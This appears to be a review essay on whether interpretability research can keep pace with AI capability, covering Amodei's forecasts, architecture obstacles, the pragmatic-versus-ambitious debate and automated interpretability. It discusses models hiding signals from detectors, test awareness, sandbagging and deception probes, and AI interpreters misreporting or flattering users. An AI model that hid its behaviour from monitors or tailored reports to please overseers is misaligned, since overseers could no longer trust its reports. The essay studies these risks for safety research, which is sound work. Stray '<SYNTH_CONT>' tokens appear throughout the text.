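In April 2025 Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has one of the largest interpretability teams, so he had reason to be both well informed and hopeful. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years the field would have an "MRI for AI", a check-up that finds most kinds of problem in a model, such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

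He was less sure that this would be soon enough. He thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he suspected that even a small model contains a billion concepts or more, so the company might have found about 3% of them. He asked governments to make companies disclose how they test their models, and to restrict chip exports to China. He argued that a lead of one or two years would let democracies use some of that time to understand their models before building more powerful ones.

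New model designs make it harder for interpretability research to keep up. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has from 8 to 256 or more small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each activation to a few of them. Barez and colleagues explain that this complicates activation patching, because a patch in one layer can change which experts the router picks in later layers. If the output changes, researchers can't easily tell whether the patched information or the change of experts caused it. Some newer language models also fill in many positions of a text at once, so methods that explain a prediction of the next word don't directly apply. Size is also a problem, since training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on graphics processors.

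Researchers have had varying success adapting steering vectors, the tuned lens and fact editing to state space models, which have a different design from transformers. New models are less of a problem for probes than for circuits, because a researcher can fit a new probe as soon as she can record the model's activations. The Jacobian lens also weakens the argument. Nanda's team applied it to an open model it wasn't developed on, using only 25 texts, whereas the Chinchilla study took months. The argument is still strong for circuit tracing.

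It is too early to judge Amodei's longer forecast, which ends between 2030 and 2035, but his 2027 goal of detecting problems reliably looks unlikely to be met. In April 2026 two of Anthropic's tools agreed only weakly on when Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested. Reliable detection also requires a company to know how many problems it misses, and researchers can so far measure that only for problems they planted.

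### Tools, favourite cases or theories

Some people think the field is aiming at the wrong thing, though they disagree about what the right thing is. Nanda wants researchers to choose problems that matter for safely developing much more powerful AI, and to measure progress on proxy tasks, which resemble those future problems but can be tested on today's models. One example is finding a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail. It still allows research driven by curiosity, but within a time limit and with a proxy task at the end to check the result. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested,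 where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

Gao, who works at OpenAI but wrote his essay as a personal opinion, wants to keep pursuing complete understanding. He compares behavioural tests to finding a software bug by printing one value at a time, which gives a little information per experiment and can mislead. A debugger shows the program's whole state and may reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also argues that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

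He also disputes that the ambitious programme has stalled. The circuit for choosing names in GPT-2 small has 1,664 channels, 64 in each of its 26 attention heads, and doesn't explain the feed-forward layers. His team's sparse networks handle behaviours of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a researcher can often understand such a circuit in a day. The team's test was also stricter. It replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over the whole range of training text, whereas the GPT-2 small study averaged over sentences much like those in its task. He next hopes for a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Such a model could teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

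The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Gao's team trained its networks to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers worked with GPT-2 small as it was. Gao acknowledges this, and also that neurons picked at random from his networks are much harder to interpret than the ones in the chosen circuits. The commenter who thinks complete understanding is impossible also objects that if the ambitious programme aims only for answers more robust than other methods provide, it is hard to say how it differs from the pragmatic one.

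One difference may appear when developers train a model to stop triggering a detector, because the model may learn to hide the signal instead of changing the behaviour. Another commenter on Gao's essay expects this problem with every method that relies on one signal, and thinks deeper understanding would let developers fix the cause. That seems right in principle, but nobody yet has that understanding of a model that matters.

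The pragmatic programme could also distort research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that work on internals takes more resources than work on behaviour but is judged by the same scores. Projects then survive if they beat a baseline, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their theories would change the world. This is a fair warning about judging basic science by its immediate uses, but Newton and Darwin are examples picked with hindsight, and many other researchers who couldn't explain the use of their work produced nothing useful.

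Potts has a similar difficulty when he lists theoretical physics, number theory and information theory as fields once thought irrelevant, because such lists leave out the fields that stayed irrelevant. His other answers are better. Some sceptics invoke Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat systems built around human knowledge. Potts replies that interpretability doesn't have to add human knowledge to a model. It can show where a general method falls short, so that engineers can find one that scales better. When others say AI needs results more than analysis, he answers that epidemiologists wouldn't say they don't need genetics.

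He also thinks the field should depend less on AI safety. He wants deeper theory, more work on questions people care about, and more cases where analysis improved a model. If his own livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he would rely first on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when those tests are no longer enough. Barez and colleagues, who are part of the safety community, take a similar position. They say the field has made real progress in extracting features, finding circuits and making targeted changes, but that the assumption that understanding makes models safer is "largely untested". They advise developers to treat interpretability as one safeguard among several. They also say that researchers who have examined 30% of a model's computations and found no mechanism for deception should report that percentage with the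 result.

The criticism that researchers neglect theories of cognition applies more to recent probes for deception and sandbagging than to early probing, which began with questions about grammar. It also applies less to 2026 than to 2025, because the work on Claude's J-space took predictions from a theory of human consciousness and tested them inside a model. Two of that theory's leading proponents suggested further experiments. One study doesn't change a field's incentives, but it shows that a company with commercial reasons to build safety tools can also test a theory of the mind.

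### Researchers that are themselves AI

Several people on both sides hope that AI will do much of the work of interpreting models. Amodei already used it in 2025 to name features, and Anthropic was trying to automate the search for circuits. One of Gao's commenters lists automation among the reasons that people might still reach complete understanding in time. Automation is a natural remedy if the main obstacle is the time it takes a person to read a graph or inspect a neuron.

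In the usual procedure, one language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and suggests what the feature detects, for example Python code that opens files. A second model gets only this description and predicts how active the feature will be on new texts. If the predictions match the real activations, the explanation passes. Newer systems, such as Mechanist, propose and test hypotheses about whole mechanisms.

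Barez and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. An AI system with a bias can repeat it across millions of features, whereas a human researcher who misreads one feature may read the next correctly. The system may also report mainly its successes, or tailor its explanations to please the user. If developers use the explanations to improve the model that writes them, the errors may reinforce themselves.

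Their first safeguard is to have experts review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones other checks have flagged. Automation is attractive when there are many explanations, but then even 5% is a lot to read. Neuronpedia alone hosts 1.3 million explanations, and reviewing 5% of them, or 65,000, at five minutes each would take one person more than 5,400 hours, almost three years of full-time work. A smaller sample is enough for some purposes. For example, reviewing 1,000 random explanations would give the overall error rate to within about three percentage points. But reviewers couldn't tell from that rate whether the explanation of one particular feature, such as one involved in deception, is wrong.

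Automation therefore helps most with speed, and only where results are easy to check. An AI system can run thousands of interventions overnight, and it can keep working towards a strict test such as Gao's even while its scores stay close to zero. Without such a test, it will mostly produce plausible explanations faster than people can find the mistakes in them.
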